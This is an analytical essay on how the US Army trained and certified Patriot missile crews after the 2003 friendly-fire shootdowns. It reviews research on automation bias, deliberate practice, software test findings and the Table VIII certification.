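The Navy's research after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 also found that good decisions depend mostly on situation awareness, an accurate grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Better displays can't give situation awareness to people who lack the expertise to interpret them, so Hawley and Mares argue that better consoles are no substitute for training. The scenario cycle comes from a book on the Navy's research.

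Some later researchers have treated the Navy as the opposite of the Army. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the air defence system on Navy warships. The two systems offer nearly the same options. Each can identify tracks by itself or leave this to people, and each can recommend a shot or fire unless somebody stops it. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while on an Aegis ship several qualified sailors work to identify a track even when the system is running automatically.

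Relying on people has its own dangers, as the Vincennes case shows. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had been warned of an attack that weekend, reported a military aircraft descending. They shot it down, and nearly 300 people died. The Patriot crews of 2003 made a different error when they believed a wrong display. Training that taught only distrust of the system could make errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

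The comparison is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. One of Kahn and colleagues' main sources for the Navy's sceptical attitude is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The Navy may have become more sceptical because of the Vincennes, in which case the disaster doesn't show that sceptical crews fail.

The manual warns that friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to send aircraft to look at a doubtful contact. But if time is short and the contact hasn't given the right reply, sailors must assume it is an enemy. A crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado, whose transponder was silent.

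### An example: one friendly jet in a Table VIII battle

The invented scenario below, which uses round numbers, shows how a trainer could apply the cycle to the air battle in Table VIII.

The battery defends a port and an air base. The battle includes four hostile aircraft and two ballistic missiles, much as a crew would expect, but the trainer adds a friendly jet returning to the base with a dead transponder. When the jet is 25 kilometres away, it starts to descend, and its symbol changes from an unknown aircraft to an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery.

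The jet flies at 250 metres per second. If the crew has to launch before a real missile comes within 10 kilometres, they have the 60 seconds it takes the jet to cover the 15 kilometres to that point. This matches the UK government's estimate of how much time the crew that shot down the Tornado had. After 45 seconds the jet levels off, and the software changes the symbol back to an aircraft.

The crew can notice that the track was classified as an aircraft a moment ago and that its speed is low for an anti-radiation missile. No hostile aircraft is in a position to have launched one, and the track is following a return route from the airspace order that the crew processed before the battle. The missing transponder reply does not establish whether the track is friendly or hostile.

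The crew can then open the track's data page, send another friend-or-foe challenge, check the return routes or ask the battalion who is flying. The trainer has the battalion take 40 seconds to answer, so a crew that only waits for the radio uses up most of its time.

Finally, the officer has to decide. A good decision would be to put a hold on the track and tell the crew what would reverse the hold, such as a jump in speed or the track still approaching at 10 kilometres. Meanwhile, the assistant has to keep fighting the ballistic missiles.

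| Part of the job | What the evaluator looks for | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody says that the symbol doesn't fit the track | Within 15 seconds |
| Query | The crew makes a check that could tell a jet from a missile | At least one check, in any order |
| Decide | The officer holds fire and states what would change the decision | Before the track reaches 10 kilometres |
| Whole battle | The friendly jet survives and the crew engages the real threats in time | All of these, or a "No-go" |

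The evaluator uses the first three rows to diagnose what went wrong and the last row to decide whether the crew passes. A crew that saved the jet by freezing would meet part of the whole-battle standard, but the evaluator would see from the first three rows that it had been lucky.

This battle needs to be paired with a second one, or crews will learn that the odd missile symbol is always a friend. In the second battle, the symbol also appears at 25 kilometres, but the track is a real anti-radiation missile flying at 750 metres per second. It covers the 15 kilometres in 20 seconds, and the crew has to shoot. A crew therefore can't pass both battles by always firing or always waiting. A crew that decides by tossing a coin has a one in four chance of passing both, and a one in 64 chance of passing three different pairs.

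Opening the speed page is enough to tell these two tracks apart, so after a few runs the scenario could become another rote drill. That drill would be useful, but it might not have saved the F/A-18 if interference gave that false track a believable speed. Later scenarios would need a misleading speed and a useful clue somewhere else, such as in a neighbouring battery's reports.

Hawley and Mares would probably place this battle after Table VIII, since they wanted novice crews to learn on battles without tricks. There is still a good case for putting it in Table VIII, because a crew must pass that test before it may go to war.

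### How long should it take?

Hawley and colleagues thought that US Patriot crews trained for far too little time. They asked people who knew the system how long soldiers took to qualify, and compared the answers with the time needed to qualify for two similar jobs.

| Job | Minimum time | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| US tactical control officer | About 8 months | Four months of Patriot school, then as little as four months in a unit |
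| US tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli tactical control officer | 31 months | Training and service as an assistant, officer courses, a year in a unit, then a tactics course |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months | Four months at the academy, then a two- to three-year apprenticeship |

Israeli operator training also differed in that it covered only the air battle, with no maintenance. Operators took regular practical exams after certification, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

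The gap between the two armies is much smaller for assistants than for officers. An Israeli assistant trained for four months, spent at least four more as a supervised observer, and then took a two-month advanced course, for a total of at least 10 months, close to the US figure. The 31 months for an Israeli officer include this time as an assistant and a three-month general officers' course. Hawley and colleagues avoided claiming that Israel or the FAA had the right answer, and they gave no figures on whether longer training led to fewer mistakes.

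Their other argument relied on Donald Norman's 1993 rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Norman equated this with two years of full-time effort, which works out at about 48 hours a week without a holiday. A US assistant who worked 40 hours a week for nine months would reach about 1,560 hours, even if every hour counted. An Israeli officer could reach about 5,400 hours in 31 months, but only if officer school and ordinary battery duties counted as practice. The benchmark jobs match the rule in calendar time but probably fall well short of it in hours of coached practice.

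Little evidence supports the rule as a threshold. Ericsson and Neil Charness put the figure at 10,000 hours, and Hawley and colleagues concede that the number depends on how one defines an expert. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, reviewed more than 25 years of writing by Ericsson and others and found that the definition of deliberate practice had shifted, which makes any count of hours hard to test. In 2014 the same three psychologists pooled earlier studies and found that practice accounted for about 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music and less than 1 per cent in professions. Ericsson objected that many of those studies counted practice that no coach had supervised.

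*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large review, found that world-class performers in several fields had practised a wider range of disciplines and progressed more slowly at first than people just below them. But the Army doesn't need world-class operators. Patriot crews more closely resemble the young and less exceptional performers in earlier studies, for whom more practice in the discipline itself went with better results.

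This research undermines the 5,000-hour figure, but not the advice to practise more with a coach. Hawley and colleagues didn't need the figure to make their case. Elsewhere in the same report, they argue that soldiers learn at different speeds and should leave training when they reach a set level of proficiency, not after a fixed number of hours. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that there is "no way to avoid the 5,000 hour rule". If the Army had good whole-job tests, it could find out how long its own soldiers needed.

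### Most crews will not get there

Hawley and colleagues doubted that their programme would make most crews adaptive. They repeated a warning from Gary Klein and Linda Pierce that most crews could become adaptive but most would not, and predicted that adaptive crews would be "the exception rather than the rule" under the training conditions of the time.

They blamed three things. The Army allowed too little time and moved soldiers on too soon. Training was not good enough because it lacked coaches, equipment and scenarios. And soldiers had to want to study the system deeply in their own time, which a commander can't order them to do. Their model for this motivation was the Army's warrant officer pilots, who keep flying for their whole careers and earn respect for flying well, while other officers go on to staff jobs and command.

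Hawley and Mares sounded more hopeful a year later. They wrote that adaptive expertise develops as a "natural consequence" of following a basic strategy rigorously over a long period, with harder scenarios and focused feedback. The two statements are compatible because this strategy depends on the time and coaches described as missing a year earlier. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had still not adopted the new approach.

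Even if only a minority of crews will ever become adaptive, an army can still put its best people in the control van, as Israel did. During alerts, Israeli Patriot crews consisted of three officers, all first lieutenants or captains. The US crew on the sample form from 1994 had one officer, a newly arrived second lieutenant.

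## What the Army changed and what its tests found

In 2004 Hawley's team recommended that the Army give operators more control over Patriot's automation and develop more expert crews. The Army acted more fully on the first recommendation. In late summer 2005 Robert Lennox, the general who had replaced Vane at Fort Bliss, asked the researchers to stay for at least another year to help carry out their recommendations. They would also assess how soldiers performed in an upcoming test of new Patriot software.

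### Training for the 2006 test

The Army updates Patriot's software in numbered versions called post-deployment builds. Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) was meant to correct many of the faults revealed in Iraq. The Army also used the PDB-6 test to try out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, the people there would take over the decision to fire from the crews in the vans. Hawley saw this as the air defence branch's tacit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. The new centre had to give its staff a more accurate picture of the airspace before the time to launch ran out.

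The Army planned a limited user test for 2006, in which a real unit would use the software before other units received it. The unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team watched with growing alarm as the unit completed its training events but individual soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

The researchers had described most of the causes in their 2006 report on training. Trainers focused more on getting through the events than on what soldiers could do afterwards. They neglected the air battle, the unit's main job in the test. Their standards and methods were inadequate, and their after-action reviews gave soldiers too little useful feedback.

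During the test, crews again "shot down" friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003. Tracks dropped off the screen, the system wrongly matched tracks from different sources, and vans lost their network connections. Hawley calls these events "all-too-frequent" but gives no count.

It is hard to tell how far the software was to blame, because when a badly trained crew fires at a friendly aircraft, the cause may be the software, the crew or both. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls a test "hollow" if it takes place as required but people learn little from it about the system. Hawley thought the 2006 test was becoming hollow. He saw planners rewrite many of the events to work around things the soldiers couldn't do. If the rewriting made the test easier, the crews' mistakes are more worrying.

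The testers also gave little attention to soldier performance. The Army classed it as a "supportability" issue, separate from system performance, and the testers wanted to measure it mostly with questionnaires. Operators who are new to a piece of software often "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley put it, so their opinions can miss its most serious problems. *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli et al., 2012), a review for the Pentagon, makes the same criticism, but its account of the test draws heavily on Hawley's and so adds little independent evidence.

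The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Even so, Hawley says the Army mostly ignored these training problems in its request to release the software. He describes "enormous pressure" on his team to support a conditional release, with a promise that the problems would be fixed later.

The Army had no reliable way to make sure that its schools and units fixed faults in their training, and nobody outside them had that job. If a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to write a "get well" plan, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors its progress. If the fault is in the training, the command that runs the Army's schools or the commands that own the units are responsible for fixing it. The evaluator judged that it could inform those commands but could not require a plan or even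 a reply.

### Weapon Safe

The Army fixed one fault in the controls. After the war, some units began routinely keeping launchers on standby, even though this practice had contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, as Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

Developers replaced this workaround with a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, the operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track, so they don't need to keep the launchers on standby. On Sheridan's scale of automation, this moves Patriot back from level six to level five.

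If Weapon Safe had been on, the order to bring launchers to ready would not have been enough to launch a missile at Lieutenant White's aircraft, because someone would still have had to approve the shot. But Weapon Safe does not help when operators believe a wrong symbol and approve the shot, as the crews in both shootdowns might well have done.

Asking for consent also takes time, which is a serious drawback when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. The article gives no figures on how much time Weapon Safe adds or how often crews have used it to refuse a launch.

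Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each improvement to the controls increased the need for training. Weapon Safe, for example, requires the crew to approve every launch, so whether the battery fires depends more on the crew's judgment.

### A demonstration of deliberate practice

Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration to show the Army what better training could look like. Staff at a facility where crews practise with the whole chain of command had often told the researchers that crews arrived unprepared, and many needed extensive remedial training before they could use the facility's more advanced exercises. The training gap came after soldiers had learned the basics and before they joined large exercises.

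Units did most of this middle training on the simulator built into the control van. Brooks and colleagues report that instructors could not freeze a battle, replay it or run a demonstration, and that the program gave trainees no automatic feedback. These limits made it hard for a coach to stop at a doubtful track and ask the crew what it thought it was seeing. A 1988 review had already found that the simulator offered few scenarios and that crews learned where and when the targets would appear.

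The demonstration was meant to show what training for expertise would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. The team combined separate training equipment with new lessons taught by expert military operators, who used deliberate practice. The trainees came from an operational unit.

The team's 2007 report describes a demonstration that used the Reconfigurable Tactical Operations Simulator, on which an instructor can write scenarios and script events to happen at set times. The demonstration involved the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, whose soldiers had seen false missiles on their screens in Kuwait in 2003.

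Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the results were "positive" on all three counts. He did not say how many soldiers took part, how long they trained or how they scored, and he mentioned no comparison group. The demonstration is good evidence that a Patriot unit could train this way and that soldiers would accept it, but much weaker evidence that they would make fewer mistakes than soldiers trained the usual way for the same number of hours. Hawley called it "a tentative first step" in 2007.

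Air defence leaders then became much keener on separate simulators, and units were able to acquire them. The Army did little to follow up on the coaching, which the researchers considered the most important part. Hawley blamed habit and the Army's preoccupation with equipment, despite decades of military research showing that the design of instruction often matters more than the realism of a simulator.

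The split authority over training probably contributed too. The Army can buy a simulator through its ordinary purchasing system, but to adopt deliberate practice it would have to change what schools teach and how units spend their weeks, and keep enough experienced operators in place to coach. Hawley found that the two wars of the time and the Army's routine reassignments made Patriot units "very turbulent places".

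### The Top Gun course

The Army also created a course to produce experts. According to the U.S. Army's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course*, a web page for incoming students, the need for it grew out of experiences in the Iraq war and feedback from commanders, who wanted more emphasis on planning air and missile defence, air battle management and knowledge of the system.

The course lasts six weeks. Students must score at least 90 per cent on every written module examination. One retest is allowed, and anyone who fails it goes back to their unit. Students also design a Patriot defence plan and defend it before a review panel.

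The course mainly teaches defence design, which is where to place the batteries and how to cover the places they protect. The U.S. Army says it is "not an air battle management course". Better planning could still prevent some friendly-fire incidents, since the planners of the Tornado's return route had overlooked the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The course affects what happens at the consoles more indirectly. It admits promotable first lieutenants, the more senior warrant officers, captains and some majors, but not new second lieutenants or the enlisted assistants who press the engage switch. The Army expects graduates to mentor others when they return to their units, so the course could help supply the coaches that deliberate practice requires. How much it helps depends on how long graduates stay in jobs where they can coach crews.

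### Three software versions, one finding

The Pentagon's operational test office reports every year on how Patriot performs. Its findings on training changed little from one software version to the next.

| Software | Test | Finding on training |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006 | Demands on operators exceeded the Army's training standard (Army Evaluation Center) |
| PDB-6.5 | Before 2011 | Patriot required expertise beyond the Army's training standard (Pentagon test director) |
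| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements (Pentagon test office) |

The second finding comes from J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Hawley quotes him in Armed Forces Journal as writing that Patriot's growing complexity "requires a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard". Hawley says only that Gilmore was referring to the most recent test, which was almost certainly the test of PDB-6.5, since testing of PDB-7 began more than a year after the article appeared. Gilmore's wording is close to that of the Army's own evaluators after the 2006 test.

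The test office, DOT&E, covered PDB-7 in its annual report for 2013. According to DOT&E's *Patriot*, training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in the tests of PDB-6 and PDB-6.5. The problem was worse this time because the Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. That left many inexperienced users, and soldiers' skill varied widely.

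A unit that had not lost its best operators to transfers would probably have done better, so the test may have understated what Patriot crews could do. But if Patriot units often lose their experienced people, a depleted unit may be fairly realistic. DOT&E recommended that future tests use units with a representative spread of skill.

The test also showed that the procedures crews used against some threats lowered the system's performance, because the Army had not thoroughly examined its standard procedures before it wrote the tactics for PDB-7. More drill would only have made crews follow these flawed procedures more consistently.

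DOT&E found that the Army had satisfactorily dealt with 14 of the 21 recommendations that were still open from earlier years. "Improve Patriot training" was among the seven that remained. Three of the others bear on the events of 2003:

- **Friendly aircraft.** Test Patriot during exercises with allies that include large numbers of different aircraft types.
- **Anti-radiation missiles.** Carry out a flight test against a target that behaves like one, to check the models and simulations. The software had mistaken the Tornado for such a missile ten years earlier.
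- **Surprise.** Launch targets without warning, at any point within a long period. A crew that knows roughly when a target will appear does not have to stay alert for hours, which was what had worried General Vane.

In five flight tests over the same year, Patriot intercepted four short-range ballistic missile targets and three cruise missile targets. These results are good evidence that the missiles can hit what the crew fires at, but little evidence of whether a crew can recognise a target it should leave alone. DOT&E put details of PDB-7's performance against each kind of threat in a classified report, and its public report gives no count of friendly aircraft that crews engaged by mistake. The office expected the next operational test, of PDB-8, to begin in 2015.

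### A new analysis of the job

Hawley and colleagues had traced part of the problem to the analysis behind Patriot training, which breaks the job into tasks. According to Brooks and colleagues, the Army's original analysis split the single task of engaging targets in an air battle into 10 steps and 109 smaller steps, and analysts had not kept this list up to date as the system changed. Some of the steps were also weak checks. One confirmed that operators had trained in friend-or-foe procedures, but not that they still remembered them.

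The head of the Air Defense School and the Army office responsible for fitting equipment to people asked for a better method of analysis. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) reported the first phase of this work in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, written for the Army Research Institute, which studies training and personnel. They reviewed earlier research and found three kinds of difficulty among Patriot crews: too little expertise with automated systems, skills that fade, and poor communication within and between crews. They thought the traditional analysis paid too little attention to the points where people must make decisions or coordinate.

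Cobb and colleagues compared two replacements, both of which analysed the work of the whole crew as well as that of each soldier. One was based on the events of a mission, such as an attack by several aircraft, and what each event demanded. The other kept the Army's list of tasks but added an analysis of how much expertise a person needs to do a complex task in an ambiguous situation. They recommended the second, and the school approved it in March 2014 for use on air battle management.

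This phase consisted of a literature review and a plan, and included no measurements of crews. A report on the second phase followed in 2015. Drzymala and colleagues cite it for the finding that vigilance is hard to train outside a deployment. Patriot operators typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours in a war theatre, but soldiers rarely watch a screen for that long at home.

### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

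The institute's next project was a training program that soldiers could use on an ordinary computer. To find out what existing training left out, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings first interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and 30 in operational units, and watched two battalions train and certify for missions overseas (*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, 2017).

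The battalions fought three or four simulated battles a day. Evaluators made some of them harder by adding unexpected events, but a crew still faced a real decision, beyond putting its tasks in order, only once or twice a day. When crews did badly, evaluators reran the same scenario or a close variation, and crews tended to apply the same steps again. The goal was "doing it right, not necessarily understanding why it was right".

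This was more than a decade after the Army board complained of rote drills. Graves and colleagues had read Hawley's work and knew what he expected them to find, which may have influenced what they noticed. Still, their estimate of one or two decisions a day is more specific than anything in the earlier criticism. It also suggests the modest remedy of giving soldiers many decisions to make in a short time, with feedback on each.

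To choose the decisions, the researchers talked to 26 experienced Patriot soldiers and civilians and identified nine kinds of situation that call for judgment. These included correcting the software when it misclassified a track, reacting to the launch of an anti-radiation missile, and deciding whether a fault was serious enough to stop fighting and repair it.

The program presents a fictional war in the southeastern United States, partly to avoid classified information. The trainee sees still pictures of a radar screen and does not have to work any switches. The relevant data are already collected on one page, under headings that soldiers already use for planning: mission, enemy, terrain, troops and time. The program has five modules, and the later ones include more decisions and less help.

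Because experts often disagree about ambiguous situations, the program compares the trainee's answers with the consensus of an expert panel. Suppose the trainee has to pick three of five possible actions, A to E, and rank them. The panel chose A first, C second and E third. B and D, which it left out, both count as 4. The trainee chooses A, then C, then D, so D counts as 3 and E as 4. The program squares each difference from the panel's ranks and adds them up:

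0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

The maximum disagreement score in this example is 26, and the trainee's score is 8 per cent of that. The program rates answers below 20 per cent as "similar" to the experts' answer, those from 20 to 49 per cent as "related" and the rest as "dissimilar". A trainee who chose the panel's three actions but put E first and A last would score 8, or 31 per cent, and be rated "related".

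A good score therefore shows that a trainee thinks like the panel, which is a reasonable aim if the panel is right. The panel that reviewed the scenarios had four members, whose views varied. Some soldiers who later tried the program disputed its answers, and one pointed out that his battery's procedures called for a different response.

### Testing the trainer

Graves and colleagues tried the program on 20 soldiers of the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Thirteen were serving as tactical control assistants, and four were warrant officers. No commissioned officers took part, although the program was also meant for tactical control officers. The soldiers completed all five modules in one session, which took an average of two hours and 13 minutes.

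The soldiers averaged 76 per cent on the beginners' module, 64 per cent on the intermediate one, and 53, 42 and 48 per cent on the three advanced ones. The lower scores on later modules show that the problems were harder, but not whether the soldiers were learning, because they never took equivalent tests before and after training.

The main evidence of improvement is the soldiers' ratings of their own skills. After the session, they rated their skills before and after it in 11 areas, on a scale from 0 to 7. All 11 averages rose, and six of the increases were statistically significant. The largest increase was in setting priorities for work and tasks, from 3.94 to 4.89.

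Dealing with wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, was not among the six. Soldiers' average self-rating for it rose from 3.72 to 4.33, just short of statistical significance. That rise was larger than the rises in two of the six areas, so there is little reason to think the program helped less here. Both before and after the session, soldiers rated themselves lower only in responding to a coordinated attack on their own battery's air defences.

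Even the six significant results are weak evidence, because some of the study's 11 comparisons may have looked significant by luck. A common, rather strict correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.0045. The smallest p-value was 0.009, so none of the six would pass. People who have just spent two hours on a training program may also feel they should have improved.

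Graves and colleagues reported that soldiers felt they had learned something, but could not "definitively say" whether decisions in real operations had improved. They gave copies of the program to the school, to the team that certifies deploying units and to several headquarters. They expected it to supplement existing training and did not claim that any unit had adopted it.

The questionnaire the soldiers filled in beforehand may be more informative than the trial. Fifteen of the 20 said their unit's engagement training often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures. But 14 also said their training often or always required them to analyse information to counter wrongly classified tracks, and only three said it never did. If they remembered correctly, the Army had made some progress in closing the training gap that led to deaths in 2003, at least in this brigade.

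### How crews supervise the automation

In the 2019 study in which soldiers ranked eight problems, Drzymala and colleagues also looked for ways to train crews to supervise an automated system. They interviewed soldiers, and on nine occasions they watched training and after-action reviews.

They found that soldiers learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, particularly during deployments, when they had time and access to the equipment. Of the 31 answers to a question about which single skill would most improve a crew's supervision, eight were about knowing the system, seven were about critical or adaptive thinking, and six were about learning and remembering material, since soldiers said they had a lot to read.

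Losing track of which mode the system is in ranked fifth among the eight problems, with an average score of 4.3 out of 8. Hawley thinks the tactical director may have done this before the F/A-18 shootdown. Some soldiers dismissed the problem because their training had covered it, and others ranked it higher because it could lead to fratricide.

Evaluators of air battles mostly looked at outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile, protected its asset and avoided shooting down a friendly aircraft. This can hide weak supervision, because a crew that never questions the software can achieve all of these outcomes if no track in the battle is wrong. The researchers' seven recommendations included using standard measures of the skills themselves and teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, not only how to operate it. They also wanted crews to learn coordination methods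 before practising air battles, because crews were working these out by trial and error.

### Nobody counted the overrides

None of these Army Research Institute studies measured how often crews override the system when it is wrong, or how often they override it when it is right. Cobb and colleagues reviewed literature, Graves and colleagues measured agreement with experts on still pictures, and Drzymala and colleagues collected opinions and observed training.

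The Army had come closer to measuring this before the war. Brooks and colleagues describe a 1992 study by the research organisation RAND, based on tests of nearly all of the Army's enlisted Patriot operators in four simulated air battles. Being one category higher on the military's aptitude test improved a soldier's performance at least as much as a year's experience at the console.

In a smaller but more directly relevant experiment, published in 1997, Adelman and others put 28 pairs of Patriot tactical control officers and assistants through simulated battles. Some tracks had conflicting cues, with some suggesting a friendly aircraft and others a hostile one. Pairs that had worked together longer did better only on the tasks that crews routinely practise, and had no advantage on the tracks with conflicting cues.

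This experiment is some of the best support for the critics' main argument, because real Patriot crews gained skill at routine work that did not carry over to ambiguous tracks. It gives less support to one of their remedies. Communication training, an important part of the crew resource management that Hawley and Mares recommended, did not improve the performance of the pairs who received it. The experiment did not compare drill with deliberate practice, so it does not show whether coached practice on conflicting tracks would have done better.

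The Army Research Institute helped pay for this line of research, which ended before the 2003 war. An updated version could have used tracks the software had misclassified and compared crews trained with a coach to crews trained in the usual way.

### Hawley's assessment in 2017

By 2017 Hawley had worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years. He thought the most important change since the war was that the Army now accepted that "the system is not always right". The Army had also increased oversight of decisions to fire. Crews trained on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track.

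Soldiers' accounts support him on this. Most of the soldiers at Fort Bragg reported training on wrongly classified tracks, and most of those in the 2019 interviews said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence of what the Army taught than of how the soldiers would act in battle.

Hawley was less satisfied with the training as a whole. Courses and unit training were not substantially longer, and most changes were additions to an old curriculum. The Army had not put the new approaches into practice. Soldiers still did not stay at the consoles long enough to become truly proficient, because routine personnel practices moved them to other assignments.

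He had a personal stake in this judgment, since many of the neglected recommendations were his own. But DOT&E's findings up to 2013 match his view of the training, and Graves and colleagues found much the same emphasis on procedure a few years later.

His most serious claim is that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, though he gave no numbers or dates. He wrote that they were especially likely when a test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had not seen before or trained for. This is what one would expect if the Army had taught crews to recognise the errors of 2003 but not how to diagnose new ones.

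## Crew certification today

The Army still certifies Patriot crews with gunnery tables, and Table VIII remains the test that units talk about most. In September 2025 a warrant officer at Fort Hood, Texas, recorded a short video on what a unit needs to do to pass it. *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII* (ShirleyJones, 2025) describes the table as a "critical, intermediate-level gunnery certification" of whether a unit can work together to defend against threats from the air, and the trainers of 5-7 ADA could have described it in much the same way twenty years earlier.

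The requirements come from the *Patriot Brigade Gunnery Program*, which Graves and colleagues call the guide to training standards for Patriot units at every level. Most of what outsiders know about how units apply it comes from research reports, units' own news stories and captions to Army photographs. These sources list tasks, evaluators and intervals between tests, but they seldom give pass marks and don't describe individual scenarios. The scenarios matter most to the dispute over drills because they determine whether a crew ever has to question what its screen shows.

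### Who reaches the console

The basic tables are meant to ensure that each soldier knows the equipment before joining a crew. The Army also uses aim levels, which rank simulated battles by difficulty, to keep soldiers from attempting fights that are beyond them.

How much of this a newcomer learns in school depends on rank. In research done between 2014 and 2016, Graves and colleagues found that warrant officers had by far the most thorough preparation. Their basic course lasted 35 weeks, including six or seven weeks on tactics that centred on Tables I to IV. To graduate, a student needed at least 80 per cent on every exam and on a practical air battle at level 5, the level that 5-7 ADA had used for Table IV. These students were also mid-career sergeants who already knew the system well.

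New lieutenants had 12 weeks of technical training, only a fraction of it on Patriot, because most lieutenants were going to other kinds of units. Enlisted operators had a 20-week course, after which most went to jobs outside the control van.

The people with the most schooling usually did not operate the consoles. Warrant officers could serve as tactical control officers, and several told the researchers they had, but the team saw only lieutenants in that role. The tactical control assistant is normally a sergeant or staff sergeant, but the researchers saw specialists, one or more ranks lower, in the job, and one private who did it routinely. So a decade after the 2003 war, some units were still putting inexperienced people in key positions.

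Battery trainers, who prepare new arrivals for the tables, had no official position either. They did the work on top of another job, often with little preparation and with teaching material they had written themselves. One unit chose a specialist because he had a "knack for teaching". He may well have been a good choice, but this arrangement is far from the full-time coaches with recent experience that deliberate practice calls for.

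### Table VIII in 2026

The intermediate tables turn trained individuals into a crew, and Table VIII tests that crew. Two accounts from one battalion, 1-62 ADA, show what the test covered in 2026. In February, *1-62 ADA Conducts Table 8 Gunnery Drill to Build Air Defense Readiness* (Epperley, 2026) described it as an evaluation of whether crews can "detect, track, and engage simulated aerial threats". In April, a caption in Epperley's *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA* emphasized quickly moving, setting up and taking down the launchers, radar and antenna masts.

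Both halves were already in 5-7 ADA's task list, but the reason units give for moving has changed. When 4-3 ADA took Table VIII in 2014, Captain Jessica Perales, one of its battery commanders, told the U.S. Army that crews had to set up without damaging the equipment or hurting themselves. In 2026 the stated purpose was to make the battery harder for an enemy to detect.

Recent fighting explains the change. Air defence soldiers and their systems have come under attack in the Middle East, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Working To Better Protect Its Air Defenses*. A Patriot radar has to transmit to work, which gives away its position, so a battery that takes too long to pack up may not survive until its next air battle. Critics of drill don't object to drilling crews to pack up quickly. But a unit has a fixed number of training days, so if it now needs more practice at moving, it has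 less time for other training.

It is unclear from the Army's unit accounts, which describe Table VIII as a single certification, whether a crew can now certify separately in parts of it, such as mobility and air battle management. This would matter to a commander reading a readiness report, because a battery that had passed only the mobility part would be ready to move but not yet ready to shoot.

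The advanced tables are the least visible. Graves and colleagues reported that by 2017 a battery was supposed to have its first and second crews certified at both Table VIII and Table XII. That same year, Neff (2017) announced in *Train as you Fight* that Delta Battery of the 1st Battalion, 1st Air Defense Artillery, had become the first in the Pacific to complete Table XII as a whole battery. If that is right, completing Table XII was more a goal than a routine in the Pacific, where the Army took the missile threat seriously.

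The battery's Table XII exercise took four weeks. Crews fought advanced air battles, reloaded missiles in a hurry and worked through simulated chemical attacks, while higher headquarters repeatedly changed the threat and the battery's alert state. These changes made the test harder than the difference between 5-7 ADA's two lists suggested. But Neff mentions no friendly aircraft or faulty track, and adapting to new orders does not require a crew to doubt its software.

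### Evaluators, repeat tests and failure

In Lessmeister's 2015 account, the master evaluator came from the battalion taking the test, but practice varies. The U.S. Army reported that for 4-3 ADA's Table VIII in 2014, an inspection team from the brigade above went through the tasks with the crews step by step. Outside graders have less reason to be lenient, although a brigade also has an interest in reporting that its battalions are ready.

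Units preparing to deploy face a more independent test, run by the Standardized Patriot Evaluation and Assessment Reporting (SPEAR) team. SPEAR belongs to the Army command responsible for many of the service's Patriot units. When Graves and colleagues observed the team, it had a permanent staff, experts picked from the Patriot battalions, and contractors who were all retired Patriot warrant officers or sergeants. The contractors ran the simulators, and role-players acted as higher headquarters over realistic radio links. Observers sat in the vans, listened to the radio traffic and read the recorded messages. An event could last two weeks, sometimes with a break in the middle for the unit to go home and work on its weaknesses.

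This evaluation addresses several of Hawley and Mares's complaints about grading, since the evaluators were experts and did not work for the commander of the crews they assessed. But a good evaluation takes too much labour for a battalion to run one itself every few months.

Published figures on how often crews must recertify differ. In 2014 the U.S. Army described Table VIII as typically a twice-yearly event. A caption in the U.S. Army's *Keen Sword 25*, from an exercise in Japan in October 2024, refers to tasks that each crew must master "annually". The Army may have lengthened the interval, or units may test more often than the minimum. The caption is also careless on technical points, since it identifies the radar in the picture as an AN/TPY-2, which belongs to THAAD, another missile defence system, while Epperley lists the AN/MPQ-65 for Patriot.

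If the interval is now a year, it is long given how quickly these skills fade and crews change. If an assistant moves to another post three months after Table VIII, the battery has a new crew, regardless of the date on the certificate.

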